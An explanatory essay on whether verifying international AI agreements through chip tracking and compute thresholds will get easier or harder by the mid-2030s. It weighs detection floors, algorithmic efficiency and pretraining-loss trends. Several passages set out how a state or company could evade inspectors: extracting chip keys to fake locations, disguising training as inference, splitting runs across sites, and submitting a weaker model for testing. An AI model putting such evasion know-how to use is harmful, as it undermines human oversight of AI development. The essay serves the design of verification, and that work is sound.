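# Whether AI verification will get easier or harder over the coming decade

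## What AI verification would check, and why it relies on chips

AI verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a state or company is keeping an agreement about artificial intelligence. Such an agreement might cap the size of AI systems, require safety tests before release, or ban certain uses. Verification matters most between rival states, because neither can freely send auditors into the other's territory, and each stands to lose if it keeps a limit that the other secretly breaks. Most proposals would check the specialized chips used to build and run AI, and the data centers that house them. Whether those checks will work better or worse by the mid-2030s is disputed, because software and hardware are changing in ways that help violators, while new monitoring tools help inspectors.

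Past arms control gives some reason to think that agreements do badly without verification. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, compared five international security arrangements covering technologies with both civilian and military uses. They judged inspection powers vital to the agencies that police nuclear and chemical weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal inspection process, and the Soviet Union, a party to it, ran a secret weapons program until defectors exposed it. Five cases cannot show how much of the difference is due to inspections, since states may accept inspectors mainly where they already mean to comply. Still, the Soviet program suggests that relying on states to report their own compliance is risky.

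### Training, inference and compute

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. In training, a computer adjusts those numbers repeatedly until the model produces the right outputs for its data. Inference is the use of the finished model, for example to answer a question. One training run can occupy thousands of chips for months. A single inference takes far less computation, though a popular service performs billions of them.

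Both activities consume compute, meaning processing power or the total amount of calculation performed. The usual unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point. For a standard language model, a common rule of thumb puts training compute at

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where a token is a fragment of text about the length of a short word. A model with 400 billion parameters that learns from 15 trillion tokens therefore needs about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Inference takes roughly 2 FLOP per parameter per token and uses much the same arithmetic, so most chips that can do one job can do the other.

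A compute threshold is a fixed amount of training FLOP above which certain rules apply. Two are already law. Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Its developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models above 10^26 FLOP and counts later fine-tuning toward the total.

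The number of chips needed to reach these thresholds can be estimated using Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip that is the usual reference point. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second in the arithmetic typical of training. Real training runs achieve perhaps 40% of that, or about 3.5 × 10^19 FLOP per chip per day. At that rate, reaching the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP in 100 days takes some 2,900 H100s. With servers and cooling included, they draw around 4 megawatts and would fit in a modest industrial building. Reaching the Californian threshold of 10^26 FLOP in the same time takes 29,000 H100s, in a facility that would be hard to overlook and would draw around 40 megawatts, about what 30,000 American homes use.

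Both laws depend heavily on what developers report about themselves. The UN Scientific Advisory Board cautioned in *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, that self-reporting does not replace external oversight. Courts, fines and whistleblowers can partly compensate within one country, but there are far fewer such safeguards between countries.

As of early December 2026, no treaty limits AI training, and nothing the United States and China have announced limits it or gives either side a right to inspect. The two governments held one round of talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and later that year Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In mid-2026 the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* still called that the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries.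 Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that they agreed at a Beijing summit in May 2026 to launch new talks on AI safety. In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The new talks opened in September within the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Days later, at the end of Xi's visit to Washington, the governments announced a standing dialogue, with the next round due in November, and a channel for AI incidents, which Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) confirmed from the Chinese side. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents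 would warrant using the channel. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then said the two had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That same week, the US Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced chips. The Asia Society expects a process of at least one to two years to produce a layered set of narrow measures, starting with risks such as cyberattacks and biological misuse, rather than a single arms-control treaty.

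### What a verifier would need to establish

If two states agreed not to train models above some threshold, a verifier would need to establish three things, each with different evidence: where the chips are, what the declared chips are doing, and whether anyone is running chips at an undeclared site.

Locating chips mostly means counting them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects powerful AI to kill everyone if anyone builds it under current conditions, sets out the options in the *Summary* of its longer paper on verification mechanisms. Inspectors could visit data centers, count the chips, look for tampering and leave cameras behind, much as American and Russian inspectors visited each other's nuclear sites under the START treaties. This would require permission to enter but no new technology. Chips could also report their approximate locations by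 answering signals from several servers. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within two milliseconds means the chip is within 300 kilometers of the server. But the chip must prove its identity with a secret key, which a well-equipped state could extract from current chips and use to answer from somewhere else. MIRI recommends tracking chips rather than data centers, partly because many data centers do no AI training and partly because so few companies can make the chips.

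Knowing where a chip is does not show what it is doing. An operator may claim that its chips are only serving customers, but inspectors can't confirm this from the hardware alone, because the same chips can train models. They also need evidence of the chips' activity. Operators could keep logs for later audit, inspectors could repeat a sample of the logged work on hardware that both sides trust, and instruments outside the chips could record power draw and network traffic. Large training runs are somewhat easier to detect because they need fast connections among many chips, which produces a distinctive pattern. MIRI concedes that these indirect methods are hard to make robust against an operator who is trying to defeat them, especially as algorithms improve and training spreads over more sites. A pattern that distinguishes training from inference when operators are honest may fail when an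 operator tries to disguise one as the other.

Undeclared sites are harder to check, because logs and meters work only where someone has installed them. Evidence has to come from chip factory and sales records, satellite images, electricity use, intelligence and insiders. Wasil and colleagues recount, for example, that Iran secretly invested in its nuclear program from the late 1990s and that an opposition group exposed the work in 2002. International Atomic Energy Agency inspections followed that disclosure.

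Even a small gap in the count of chips could hide a large training run. Suppose the world's computing capacity equals ten million H100s, and inspectors have accounted for 99% of it. The missing 1% equals 100,000 H100s. By the arithmetic above, those could complete a 10^26 FLOP run in about a month and a 10^25 run in three days, if someone gathered them in one place. Many of the missing chips would be broken, miscounted or scattered among small owners, but a verifier could not tell on paper whether a gap of this size was an honest accounting error or a secret data center.

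### Why proposals rest on compute

Governments worry about what a model can do, and a limit on training compute is a proxy for that. In principle they could check a model's capabilities directly, but the science is not ready. The UN Scientific Advisory Board judged that techniques for examining the inner workings of models cannot yet reliably verify their properties to another party. MIRI adds that, as of 2026, capabilities are outpacing evaluators' ability to test them, and that a developer might submit a weaker model for testing than the one it uses. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) treats translating broad goals into "concrete, checkable claims" as a separate step, before choosing among oversight, proofs and infrastructure as ways to check them. A rival's inspectors could confirm that a site holds 20,000 chips, but they could not yet confirm that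 a model is safe.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board gives several reasons for choosing compute. The most capable models need a great deal of it. By the Board's figures, the amount used in training has doubled about every six months for a decade, a roughly millionfold increase. Chips in such numbers require buildings, power lines and cooling, which leave physical traces. Chips can also be counted and their speed measured, so an agreement can set a numerical limit. Because they are physical objects, a supplier can refuse to deliver them. Production is also concentrated. A single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, so a verification system would need the cooperation of relatively few firms.

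The other two ingredients of AI, data and algorithms, have almost none of these properties. Fifteen trillion tokens of text take up about 60 terabytes, which fits on a few hard drives. An improved training method may fit on a few pages, and a researcher can memorize it and carry it across a border. The finished model is no easier to contain, because 400 billion parameters at two bytes each take up 800 gigabytes. Once someone has copied such a file, no inspector can establish that every copy is gone. Compute is the only ingredient that is bulky, at least until the training run ends.

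Some of these reasons could weaken while others hold. A second country could learn to make advanced chips, which would make production less concentrated but leave data centers as visible as before. Better algorithms could let a violator reach the same capability with fewer chips, which would leave smaller physical traces even if every chip could still be counted. The case for relying on chips is also stronger for training than for use, because a state that steals or downloads a finished model skips the step that compute limits are designed to catch. MIRI itself calls training compute a "useful, though imperfect, proxy" for capability.

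### What "easier" and "harder" mean

Claims that verification is getting easier or harder often leave out the scale of measurement. Four quantities cover most of what people mean.

The detection floor is the smallest violation that a verification system can be expected to find in time. For a limit on training, the natural units for the floor are FLOP or chips. A system that would reliably notice a secret site with 100,000 chips, but not one with 3,000, can enforce the Californian threshold against a violator who wants to finish training quickly, but can hardly enforce the European one at all. For the same reason, a system that can spot a frontier run (one of the largest in the world at its date) may still miss a threshold-size run (one that only just crosses a fixed line).

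Time to detection is the delay between the start of a violation and the other side having convincing evidence of it. This delay matters relative to how long the violation lasts. Annual inspections, for example, would usually catch a 100-day training run only after it had finished. Late detection may be a bigger problem for AI than for nuclear arms control, because a trained model is a file, which is harder to find and destroy than a bomb.

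Verification takes money, staff and years of development. The UN Scientific Advisory Board found that experts disagree widely about what it would take to build verification features into chips. The most hopeful think mass production could begin within two years for tens of millions of dollars, while the most doubtful think such features can't be built at all. This disagreement mostly reflects how little anyone has built so far.

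The last quantity is how much the inspected party must reveal. Even the location and capacity of a data center can give away military or commercial secrets, which the Board calls the "transparency-security tradeoff". This tradeoff can determine whether the parties reach any agreement. Wasil and colleagues note that the United States rejected a proposed verification method for the Biological Weapons Convention partly out of concern for companies' proprietary information.

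Improving on one of these measures often means doing worse on another. START I, the first of the US-Russian strategic arms treaties, let each side keep inspectors around the clock at certain facilities of the other. New START, its successor from 2011, relied on periodic inspections and data exchanges. Wasil and colleagues suggest that the change was due to expense and greater trust. The later arrangement was cheaper and less intrusive, but a violation at one of those facilities could have gone unnoticed for longer. AI verification involves similar tradeoffs. A tamper-detecting power meter reveals very little about an operator's work but, as the UN Scientific Advisory Board points out, it cannot show what is being computed, so a carefully disguised training run might go undetected. Repeating a sample of the work on trusted hardware would catch more, but that hardware has to process the operator's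 code and data, and the operator needs good reason to believe that neither will leak.

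## The argument that chip-based verification must start soon

Many researchers who want to verify AI agreements by checking chips also think that the chance to do so is temporary. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. At present, building an AI system with dangerous capabilities takes a great deal of compute, which is expensive, fills visible sites and comes from a supply chain that outsiders can track.
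2. Each of those conditions is weakening.
3. A verification system that rival states would trust takes years to build.
4. So if states wait too long, they may want an agreement that they can no longer check.

The conclusion holds only if compute becomes harder to track faster than verification tools improve. It is also unclear about what has to start soon, since engineers could begin building the tools, and governments could begin registering chips, years before anyone signs a treaty.

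### Where the argument came from

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) contains an early version of the argument. Compute is easier to govern, they wrote, when reaching a given level of capability takes a lot of it, each unit is expensive, and large amounts have to run in large data centers. They thought all three conditions were slowly weakening. Better algorithms reach the same capability with fewer operations, newer chips perform more operations per dollar, and new training methods might let a developer split one run among several smaller sites. Each year, they wrote, this makes training to a given level "somewhat less governable". They did not know how long the trends would last, and they did not call for a treaty by a particular date. They advised regulators to review compute thresholds at least once a year. They also wanted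 society to use the most powerful systems, which would remain governable, to prepare defenses against weaker ones that would escape control.

Later that year, in Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, the policy writer Dean Ball drew a different lesson from similar trends. As compute gets cheaper, a fixed threshold gradually catches startups and other small developers, but if regulators raise it to spare them, models below the new threshold can soon do what only the largest models used to do. By Ball's account, GPT-4 had 1.8 trillion parameters when it launched in March 2023, and 18 months later models with 8 billion parameters matched it on key benchmarks. OpenAI's then-new o1 models also seemed to perform better with more computation during use, which a training threshold does not count. Decentralized training, which spreads one run over many sites,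 would make evasion easier still. If data centers must identify only customers who exceed a threshold, evaders know how small to keep each piece of a run.

Ball was unsure how far decentralized training would go, but some investors were already funding it. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) lists several startups in the field, including Gensyn, which had raised $43 million by 2023. But Ball did not conclude that governments should hurry. He suspected that lasting rules would need some basis other than compute thresholds.

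In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (November 2025), MIRI researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues used the same trends to argue for acting early. They wrote that delay makes it more likely that AI will speed up AI research, that ownership of AI hardware will spread, and that bottlenecks in chip supply will loosen. In their view, governments probably had no large secret facilities yet but might build them once they saw the strategic stakes. They added that limits on training work only until someone trains a dangerous model, after which inspectors would also have to monitor how people use models, which is more invasive. The group thought its proposal would probably suffice if states adopted it soon, but conceded that the political will was missing. MIRI also wants a halt to frontier development for other reasons, so the difficulty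 of verifying one later is only part of its case for urgency.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reviews 20 mechanisms and finds that those best suited to a multilateral treaty are mostly still at the research stage. It allows six to eight years or more for that part of the system. It also warns that if decentralized training keeps scaling, the physical detectability of frontier runs "could erode within a decade". Together, these estimates leave little time to spare. But the build time is disputed, and in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, MIRI's Scher and Thiergart (2024) estimated two to five years for new chips with stronger security, including the time for those chips to make up most of the world's stock.

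### A deadline, an opportunity and a stock of chips

People who say that verification must start soon may be making any of three claims, and each calls for a different response.

Part of the argument is that there is a technical deadline, after which the available evidence will be too weak whatever states agree to. But that date depends partly on politics, because governments choose how much doubt to accept. War on the Rocks describes the nuclear test-ban talks that ended in 1963, when seismologists could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake. The Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgments about tolerable uncertainty rather than seismological findings, and the treaty signed that year did not cover underground tests. A government that would accept a one-in-three chance of missing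 an AI violation has a later deadline than one that would accept only a one-in-twenty chance.

Another argument is that political opportunities for verification are rare. The Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University (2026) argues that verified arms control requires mutual trust at a time of high mutual vulnerability, and that these conditions held only from the late Cold War until post-Soviet optimism collapsed. New START expired in February 2026 without a successor. If opportunities are this rare, states should be ready to use one, but the next few years may not offer the best one. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes that the Cuban Missile Crisis and the attacks of September 11 brought relatively quick cooperation, and suggests that an AI disaster or near miss could do the same. That is a reason to prepare tools even with no agreement in sight.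 The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, recommended in 2026 that Washington use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures, so that they are available if leaders later want them.

The remaining claim concerns chips without security features that would help inspectors, which accumulate with every year of production. Suppose the world's computing capacity equals ten million H100s and doubles every year. If all new chips had such features from today, ten million H100-equivalents would lack them, compared with forty million if the change came two years later. New chips would soon outnumber the old ones in either case, but Scher and colleagues argue that the risk depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share. They have a point where an agreement sets a fixed limit, because ten million H100s could complete over 300 runs of 10^26 FLOP in 100 days. But chips wear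 out and owners replace them, so delay would prolong the risk by years without permanently preventing verification.

### How two rates set the deadline

A simple model shows what the technical deadline depends on. Its numbers are purely illustrative. Suppose the smallest training run that could produce a dangerous model is 100 times the detection floor, the smallest violation that inspectors would catch. Better algorithms shrink that run by a factor *a* each year, while better tools lower the floor by a factor *b*. Then

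margin after *t* years = 100 × (*b* / *a*)^*t*

and the margin falls to 1, where inspectors start to miss dangerous runs, after

*t* = ln 100 / (ln *a* − ln *b*) years.

If the compute needed for a dangerous run falls by a factor of four each year and the floor stays fixed, the 100-fold margin lasts ln 100 / ln 4 = 3.3 years. If the floor also falls by a factor of two each year, the margin lasts 6.6 years. The table assumes the same fourfold decline throughout and varies only the floor.

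| Change in the detection floor each year | How long the margin lasts |
|---|---|
| Doubles | 2.2 years |
| Stays the same | 3.3 years |
| Falls to a half | 6.6 years |
| Falls to a third | 16 years |
| Falls to a quarter | Indefinitely |

The answer depends on the difference between the two rates, and when they are close, a small error in either one moves the deadline by many years. The starting margin matters less, since making it ten times larger adds only 1.7 years if the floor stays fixed. The real values are unknown. Scher and colleagues use a historical estimate of threefold shrinkage a year, which would give 4.2 years with a fixed floor. They concede that nobody knows what scale of training would produce particularly dangerous capabilities, and no one has measured a detection floor for secret AI training.

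More efficient algorithms reduce the compute needed for a dangerous training run. Decentralized training and unregistered chips don't change that amount, but they raise the floor by letting larger violations escape notice. An agreement could try to slow either trend. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that states may want to prohibit research that endangers verification, such as work on decentralized training methods. Baker and colleagues mention limits on making and acquiring AI hardware, and perhaps on compute-intensive experiments with algorithms, as a way to gain time, though one with significant drawbacks.

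The rates may also not be steady. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, by itself cut the computation needed for a given capability 7.2-fold. A jump of that size would use up 1.4 of the 3.3 years at once, possibly with little warning.

Tools can also improve in jumps, and the jumps may come late. Suppose the detection floor stays put for four years and new equipment then lowers it tenfold. By then the dangerous run has shrunk 256-fold, to about 0.4 of the old floor, and inspectors have been unable to detect it reliably for eight months. With the new equipment, the run is again above the floor, by a factor of 3.9, and stays above it for about another year. Missing the deadline therefore need not end verification permanently, but eight months is long enough to train a model and copy it.

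A different kind of deadline can arise after an agreement begins. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that both pause development while their stocks of chips keep growing. The trailing country starts six months behind. If it secretly resumed work on the first day, it would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen position. After a year of pause it would need 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7, because it would have more chips. A shorter catch-up time leaves less time to respond, so deterring a secret advance takes more intensive monitoring. But neither country will spend more on monitoring than it gains from cooperating. In Gan's example, the monitoring needed exceeds that limit once the catch-up time falls below 6.9 months, 18.9 months into the pause. Halving the cost of monitoring extends cooperation to month 31.8, and doubling it makes cooperation impossible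 from the start.

Gan chose the payoffs for illustration, and "deterrence" in the model means only that cheating brings no net gain on average. A secret advance would still succeed 68% of the time with just enough monitoring to deter it. The example nonetheless supports the idea that cheaper monitoring gains time. It also suggests that signing a pause early would not be enough on its own, because the pressure comes from chips that accumulate during the pause.

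### Objections and answers

The argument applies much better to a fixed limit on capability than to monitoring the frontier. Sastry and colleagues themselves note that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls over time, while the compute needed for the most capable model of the day rises. If the runs inspectors care about grow fourfold a year, as training compute recently has, a margin of 100 becomes 1,600 in two years with no improvement in the inspectors' tools. Baker and colleagues accept that states probably can't permanently prevent a fixed capability from spreading. They would instead use verification to oversee development near the frontier, so that governments understand new capabilities and prepare defenses before others acquire them.

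That seems right for agreements that let development continue subject to testing and reporting. It is less helpful to those who want a long pause. Once an agreement freezes the frontier, the compute needed to reach or pass that fixed level of capability starts to fall. Preparing defenses may not always work either. Scher and colleagues expect some technologies, possibly including biological weapons, to be cheap to use and infeasible to defend against. The frontier also stays easy to spot only while larger training runs keep producing better models.

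Others may reply that states can add the tools later. Baker and colleagues think that some network taps and power sensors could be fitted to existing chips, although the strongest taps would need redesigned hardware around the chip. Scher and Thiergart estimate a lead time of one to three years for adding a secure processor and a tamper-proof enclosure to existing chips. They also stress that physical access, such as visits to count chips, can often replace advanced technology.

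This weakens the case for an early treaty more than the case for early work. Nobody can retrofit a chip without knowing where it is, and each year of untracked sales makes the search harder. Some of the research also has to happen in sequence. Before rivals can repeat samples of each other's work, they need a data center whose hardware both of them trust, and Scher and Thiergart think building one might take years of collaboration. The alternative is physical access, which rival states may be least willing to grant. None of the preparation requires a treaty, so governments could pay for the research and keep better records of chip sales now.

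An early treaty could also lock in the wrong measure. Ball's example of o1 is one reason to think so, and the Institute for Law & AI's *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) cautions that training compute does not track all the risks of AI or show precisely how harmful a model may be. Negotiators can allow for revision, as Scher and colleagues do, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that updates to thresholds tend to lag behind improvements in algorithms. A more promising answer is to build verification equipment that does not depend on a particular rule. Baker and colleagues observe that very different rules pose much the same verification problem of establishing what models, data and code someone used at large scale. A chip registry or a trusted data center would still be useful if negotiators later changed the threshold or replaced it with a required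 test.

That answer works only while the danger comes from large-scale computing. Sastry and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold 2, which predicted protein shapes better than any human after training on fewer than 10^23 operations, about a hundredth of what GPT-4 took. A threshold low enough to cover such specialized models would also cover a great deal of harmless work. A treaty based on compute would handle these models badly whether states signed it in 2027 or in 2035.

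## Software progress and the computation a given capability needs

How long chip-based checks stay useful depends heavily on how fast better software shrinks the training run that a violator would need. The quantity that matters is algorithmic efficiency, meaning how much capability a given amount of training compute buys. If efficiency doubles, a developer can train an equally good model with half the FLOP. If it improves by a factor *g* every year, the compute needed for a fixed capability after *t* years is

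C(*t*) = C₀ / *g*^*t*

where C₀ is the compute needed today. The best-known older estimate, which Ho and colleagues published in 2024, puts *g* at about 3. They studied language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved roughly every eight months. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today takes 10^26 / 3^5, or about 4 × 10^23, in five years. A 100-day run would then need about 120 H100s instead of 29,000, even without better chips. They would fit in 15 ordinary servers and draw less than 200 kilowatts, which many office buildings exceed.

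### How researchers estimate efficiency, and how far they disagree

One way to measure software progress is to estimate how much compute older methods would have needed to match a new model. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. Based on how its 2025 methods improve with added compute, the company calculates that they would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the 2026 model, so efficiency has risen about threefold in a year. Davidson has heard rumors of tenfold yearly gains at AI companies and guesses that they come from calculations like this.

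Another method is to retrain models with recipes and data from past years. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took a published training recipe and a public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on combinations of the two, and compared their scores on ten fairly easy tests. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two gains were mostly independent, so multiplying them gives a 44-fold improvement in six years, or about 1.9-fold a year.

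Developers can also differ widely in how much compute they need for the same capability at a given time. According to Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), the startup matched the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading open-weight model, with about a fiftieth of the FLOP. The run used roughly half the compute of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and cost about $500,000. This compares two developers rather than two years, so it can't be used to estimate *g*. But it means that a violator's methods could be far better than the published ones an inspector would use to judge what a small site can do.

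The table shows what the yearly estimates imply for a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today.

| Yearly gain (*g*) | FLOP needed after 5 years | H100s for that run | FLOP needed after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | 4 × 10^24 | 1,200 for 100 days | 2 × 10^23 |
| 3 | 4 × 10^23 | 120 for 100 days | 2 × 10^21 |
| 10 | 10^21 | 1 for a month | 10^16 |

Part of the disagreement is about scale, because many improvements help large runs more than small ones. In another of Davidson's invented examples, a model design that activates only some of the parameters for each token makes a 10^20 FLOP run 1.1 times as efficient and a 10^25 FLOP run four times as efficient. Patel and Han's runs went no higher than 10^19 FLOP, a ten-millionth of the Californian threshold, so they would have missed most of these gains. Patel and Han also think better model designs mattered mainly because they made very large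 runs possible. But they suspect careful data filtering matters less for large models, which have the capacity to absorb poor text. Their figure could therefore be too low or too high for runs that a treaty would cover.

A violator who wants a fixed capability needs smaller and smaller runs, whereas companies measure efficiency on runs that keep growing, so the violator loses any gain that appears only at large scale. Davidson's example corrects for this. If the company tested its 2026 methods at the 2025 scale, it would find a 2.5-fold gain instead of about 3-fold. Davidson considers the difference small for the question of whether AI progress will feed on itself, but over five years it compounds to a 98-fold reduction in the compute needed instead of a 243-fold one. Figures from the frontier therefore probably overstate how fast C(*t*) falls. Measuring the overstatement would require companies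 to publish how their newest methods perform in small runs, which Davidson has asked them to do.

### The 2026 jump in OpenAI's loss data

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, published the pretraining loss of the company's models. Pretraining is the first and usually longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki proposed loss as a common measure of progress that could inform shared safety standards.

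Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation. Researchers give the model some text it has not seen and note the probability *p* that it assigned to each token that actually came next. Then

log-perplexity = average of −ln *p*,

so a lower number means better prediction. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on OpenAI's test and a model that produced new mathematics about 0.76, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). In other words, the typical probability assigned to the correct token (the geometric mean) rose from 37% to 47%.

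METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined 13 OpenAI models tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*). In a fit of two straight lines, log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Ordinary scaling would suggest a slowdown, since each further tenfold increase in compute usually lowers loss by less than the one before.

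METR interprets the jump fairly cautiously. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a speed-up of four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend. METR's researchers would have expected a similar break in broad capability indexes, but neither their own nor Epoch AI's has one. They suggest that models also differ in how well they use extra output, such as long chains of reasoning, and that improving at this can raise test scores while loss barely moves. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though the change is less clear. It had kept declining in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat.

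The main objection centers on that flat period. In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous commenter gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years while its researchers kept finding improvements. In this account, a model code-named Spud combined those improvements around March 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described it as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw says larger runs followed within months, using computing capacity that had built up in the meantime. gw does not claim to know that this happened, but calls it the hypothesis to beat and criticizes METR for leaving it out.

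The measurements are also open to doubt. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4o splits text into tokens differently from GPT-4, and that the figures may not correct for this. OpenAI concedes that the test sample is small, and the researcher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artifact. Mowshowitz thinks this is possible but unlikely.

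gw's account seems the better starting point, because it explains both the flat years and the steep months. If it is right, the average over the whole period is a better guide to the future than the slope since February. METR's two lines imply an average fall of about 0.047 a year from late 2022 to November 2026, which is twice the early rate but less than a third of the recent one.

Neither explanation gives a value for *g*. Loss falls when developers use better methods or more compute, but only better methods reduce the FLOP that a violator needs. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis, which would help separate the two. Without those figures, the jump could mean that C(*t*) has dropped sharply, or it could mostly mean that OpenAI began making much larger runs, which are easier to detect.

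### More developers, and better models from the same chips

Efficiency gains help small developers and leaders at the same time. In 2023, Pilz, Heim and Brown distinguished an access effect, which lets more actors reach a given capability, from a performance effect, which lets each actor get more from the compute it already has.

Suppose a leading company can spend 10^27 FLOP on a run and a smaller one can spend 10^25, and efficiency improves threefold a year for both. In about two years, the smaller company will be able to do what takes 10^26 FLOP today, and the leader will be able to do what would take 10^28. The leader will still have a hundred times as much effective compute, but many more companies will be able to reach a capability that only well-funded ones could reach before.

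The access effect means that a verifier has more possible violators to look for, each using fewer chips. How quickly they appear depends on how fast good methods spread. Leading companies keep many of their methods secret, which should delay followers, although Magic's result suggests that a small company can sometimes find its own.

The performance effect weakens a compute cap even if nobody cheats. If a treaty capped training at 10^26 FLOP and software efficiency tripled every year, then after five years a run just under the cap would produce a model that would take about 2.4 × 10^28 FLOP to train today. This 243-fold gain would occur even if everyone obeyed the cap and inspectors verified it perfectly. To hold capability constant, negotiators would have to keep lowering the cap, and inspectors are less likely to notice smaller runs.

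### Capability that training FLOP does not capture

The formula for C(*t*) depends on training FLOP being the right thing to count. That was roughly true when pretraining accounted for 90% to 99% of training compute, as it did when the European Union drafted its AI Act. It has since become less true, according to a 2025 essay by the research group Epoch AI and writers from a Google DeepMind policy newsletter.

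Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to successful answers, has done the most to weaken the link between training compute and capability. Epoch AI compares GPT-4o with o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI probably built on top of it. o1 scored 77% on a test of graduate-level science questions, up from GPT-4o's 48%, and 95% on hard mathematics problems, up from 50%. Part of the gain came from letting o1 think for longer. The extra training probably used less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pretraining compute, and Epoch AI judges that spending the same compute on more pretraining would have changed almost nothing. At the Chinese company DeepSeek, reinforcement learning raised R1-Zero's score on a mathematics competition from 10% to 71%, using about a fifth as much compute as its pretraining.

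Pretraining loss does not capture such gains because it measures only the raw model, before any reinforcement learning (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). GPT-4o and o3, a later reasoning model, had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, according to Lorica (2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). That 22-point difference is large by the standards of Epoch AI's capability index. Epoch AI found that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 a year for models without reasoning.

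The faster progress may not extend to every capability. Epoch AI examined four measures, and the one built from a set of unusual machine learning tasks showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts at each task and no outside tools, and developers have not focused their reinforcement learning on such conditions. A jump in measured capability may therefore be weak evidence about the particular abilities an agreement is meant to control.

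In distillation, a small "student" model learns to imitate the detailed outputs of a larger "teacher", so the model someone uses is not the one that needed the large training run. Epoch AI's early example is DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute. Rules typically count only the compute used to train the student. A treaty could also count the teacher's, but if the teacher already exists, a violator needs only enough chips to train the student.

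Models also write training data for other models. For phi-4, a Microsoft model, producing this synthetic data took about a quarter of the pretraining compute budget. The EU counts this computation toward its threshold, while President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, did not. Current rules also leave out reward models, which grade a model's answers during reinforcement learning and can need millions of sample responses. Better definitions could fix some of these omissions, at least for declared work. But they would not help with tools such as web search and coding software, which make a finished model more capable without further training.

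Epoch AI still sees a role for training compute because developers roughly decide the amount in advance, auditors can check it afterward, and the most advanced capabilities will probably keep coming from the developers who spend the most. It recommends using compute to identify which models deserve scrutiny rather than to predict exactly what they can do. That may be enough for a law that requires tests above a compute threshold, but it is a weaker basis for a ban, because a dangerous model just below the threshold would be legal.

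### Trading training for inference

A developer can also train a smaller model and let it work longer on each problem. Ord has argued that growth in inference could derail AI governance based on training compute. In response, *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) examines whether training smaller models and letting them work longer would defeat the limits in MIRI's proposed agreement, which would ban training above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and oversight above 10^22. The paper came from a MIRI fellowship and does not necessarily represent the institute's view.

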